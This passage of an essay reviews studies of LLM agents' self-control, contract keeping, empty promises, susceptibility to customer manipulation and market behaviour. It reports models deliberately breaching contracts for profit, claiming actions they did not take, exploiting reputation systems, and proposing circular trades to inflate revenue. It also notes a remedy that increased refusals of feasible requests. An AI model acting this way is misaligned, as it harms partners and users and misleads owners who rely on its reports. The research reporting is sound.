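Bogdanov and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to show when agents gave in as well as how many reached the end. The survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. The hazard is the chance that an agent still waiting will claim at the next step. If 6 of 100 agents claim at step 1 and 2 of the remaining 94 claim at step 2, the hazard falls from 6% to about 2%, and 92% of the agents are still waiting. The analysis records agents that never claim as still waiting at step 20, without assuming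 when they would have given in.

To measure the effect of each kind of pressure, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted the equation

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β · x,

where h is the hazard at step t, α_t allows it to change over time, and x records the model and the conditions. Raising e to the power of a coefficient in β gives an odds ratio, which is how much a condition multiplies the odds of claiming at each step.

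| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Child role instead of adult | 8.65 |
| Older person instead of adult | 5.60 |
| No stated feeling about marshmallows instead of craving | 0.24 |
| Required self-questioning instead of optional | 1.10 |
| Working alone instead of seeing other agents | 0.99 |

Such ratios have a large effect over many steps. If adult agents had a 1% chance of ending their wait at each step, about 82% would wait to the end. Multiplying the odds by 8.65 raises that chance to about 8%, so only 19% would wait to the end.

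About 17% of the agents claimed early, more than a third of them at the first step. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 4,545 of the 13,780 early claims whose stated reasons Bogdanov and colleagues could classify, while GPT-4o mini made only 15. Requiring agents to question themselves slightly increased the risk of claiming early. Among the agents that claimed early, those whose explanations contained more words such as "because" and "however" contradicted themselves more often, though the rate was below 2% even in the group that used the most such words.

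An agent that claims one marshmallow at the first step may be impatient, and its preferences can still be consistent if it values one now above two later. Late claims are harder to explain by discounting, because one marshmallow is available immediately at every step while the two get closer. If an agent values rewards less the further away they are, and thinks waiting is worthwhile at step 1, it should think so even more at step 15. In the two-payment example, by contrast, the agent's preference reverses because the smaller payment becomes immediate.

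Late claims must therefore have some other cause, such as random variation between choices or a change in how the model responds as the conversation grows. The models mentioned fatigue more often in the late failures, but Bogdanov and colleagues think they were probably reproducing the way people write about self-control. Some agents may not have dropped a plan, since a model that plays an impulsive child by eating the marshmallow is arguably following its instructions. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also involves no certain loss, because an agent that claims early gets its smaller reward sooner.

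### Promises that agents break or cannot keep

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tests whether agents keep commitments to others. The agents negotiate contracts as customers or suppliers and then decide whether to honour them. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol made more profit than a cooperative reference agent by breaking contracts in up to 42% of games. The models often failed to comply even when their chance of being able to fulfil the contract was as high as 95%.

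A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. A breach that the agent intended from the beginning is not a failure to carry out a plan, and the loss falls on the partner that relied on its promise. The models were much better at protecting themselves. They retaliated against a partner's breach in at least 89.5% of the relevant games, and their rate of complying while a partner exploited them was at most 22.2%. That is encouraging, but a broken contract is easier to notice than a series of trades that each look acceptable.

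An agent may also promise something it has no means of doing. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that says it will remind you tomorrow, although it runs only when you write to it. They sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A reply failed if it promised something the agent couldn't do, claimed the agent had done something it hadn't, or promised a feasible action without calling the required tool.

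When the models had no tools and no information about their own software, 45.9% of their replies failed. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4% of its replies, though it also judged the replies. It usually avoided failure by declining or asking a question. Every model still sometimes made a promise without calling the tool needed to keep it.

This matters for resolute choice because the two-payment agent will swap back in a new session if it said it would keep the $150 but never saved that plan.

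Tang and colleagues tested three remedies on the smaller models:

- Telling the model what its software could do after the conversation cut failures nearly in half where it had no suitable tools, but changed nothing where it had a scheduler.
- Telling it to call the right tool or say no removed most failures, but also caused the largest increase in refusals of requests that it could have carried out.
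- Having a separate checker examine each reply, and rewriting those it flagged, removed more failures with fewer unnecessary refusals.

The checker agreed reasonably well with human reviewers, and its mistakes were more often false alarms than missed failures. Its success suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on a model's statement that it has recorded a plan, since software can check whether the model called the tool.

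### Concessions to customers

A customer may try to get more from a customer-service agent than the company's rules allow. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models with 100 manipulative messages across ten kinds of service. Two of the five, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every reply from 0 to 5. Zhang counted a score of 4 or 5 as a success for the customer.

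Airline support was the most vulnerable, with a success rate of about 56%. The rate was about 28% for a hotel front desk, 13% to 17% for a bank, a car dealer and a shopping hotline, and 2% to 6% for a healthcare portal, a housing service and a second-hand marketplace. Zhang also estimated a rate for each model, adjusting for the type of service and the judge.

| Model | Adjusted success rate | 95% confidence interval |
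|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to manipulate. All five models are more than a year old, so the rates for current models may be different.

Zhang scored only the first reply and gave the models no tools, so no refund was paid. The test measures how readily a model complies with an improper request. It cannot show whether a customer could gain more through a series of small requests, or whether the model would have reconsidered before paying. A model might comply because it believes a false claim or puts the customer's instructions ahead of the company's, and the scores do not distinguish between these causes. All of the concessions can be explained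 without inconsistent preferences.

A test of gradual exploitation would have to include several requests in one conversation. Suppose a customer service agent may grant a credit of up to $50 for each complaint that seems reasonable. A customer with ten such complaints could collect $500, although the company would never have agreed to that sum at once. A researcher could compare this total with what the same agent grants when it receives all ten complaints together. If the agent granted much more when the complaints came one at a time, that would suggest it was losing money by deciding each request separately, as Rabinowicz's account predicts.

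### Trading with other agents

Agents can also lose money when they trade with a better-informed agent. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which an expert seller knows more than the consumer. In one-off dealings, consumers could expect to lose money at the experts' prices, even when the prompt told the expert to dislike inequality or care about efficiency. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's definition of exploitation excludes these losses because they come from unequal information.

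Reputation systems are meant to reduce this problem, but sellers can exploit them too. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language-model sellers tried to exploit weaknesses in such a system without being told to. They concentrated on the early rounds, when buyers lost because the feedback they needed came too late. The detection rate for this kind of manipulation was 43.4%.

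*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) followed trading over a longer period. It simulates a coffee industry in which two farmers, two roasters and two retailers negotiate with one another for 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. Each firm starts with $7,000 in cash and tries to maximise its net income. The table shows averages over three runs for four of the eight models and for a simple program that follows fixed rules. The gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold.

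| Roaster | Net income | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |
| Rule-based program | $3,163 | 34% |

The program sets its prices using its own costs and the market prices it observes. It had a higher margin than six of the eight models and a higher average net income than three of them, though its income varied by thousands of dollars between runs. The best models sold at higher prices, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also paid much less for its supplies.

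A thin margin shows that a firm got poor prices, but not whether it bargained badly, misjudged demand or failed to plan its purchases. Sugiura and colleagues have released records of the runs, so other researchers could look for the pattern of a money pump by counting how often a firm sold something and then bought it back at a higher price. They would also have to check that the firm's needs had not changed between the two trades.

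Goods did sometimes travel in a circle, but for a different reason. Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target and varied the model running the rival firm. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other rivals often accepted. If each firm sells the other the same coffee for $1,000, both record $1,000 in revenue without gaining or losing cash. The dean's candidate, by contrast, paid $60 to end up with the original contract. The roasters' trades count toward their revenue targets but mislead owners who use revenue to judge how the business is doing.

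The simulation includes a safeguard against gaining net income this way. When it values a firm's remaining stock, it excludes the prices of trades between firms that also traded in the opposite direction, and it caps the price of each item. According to Sugiura and colleagues, this removes most of the profit from circular trades. The safeguard doesn't stop firms from inflating their revenue, so an owner who sets a revenue target would need a similar rule for counting sales.

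There still seem to be no comparable tests of spending limits, shared records of refused offers or approval for changes of plan. Researchers could use CoffeeBench to test a spending limit by giving it to the same model in half of the runs, then comparing the losses the limit prevented with the profitable trades it blocked.
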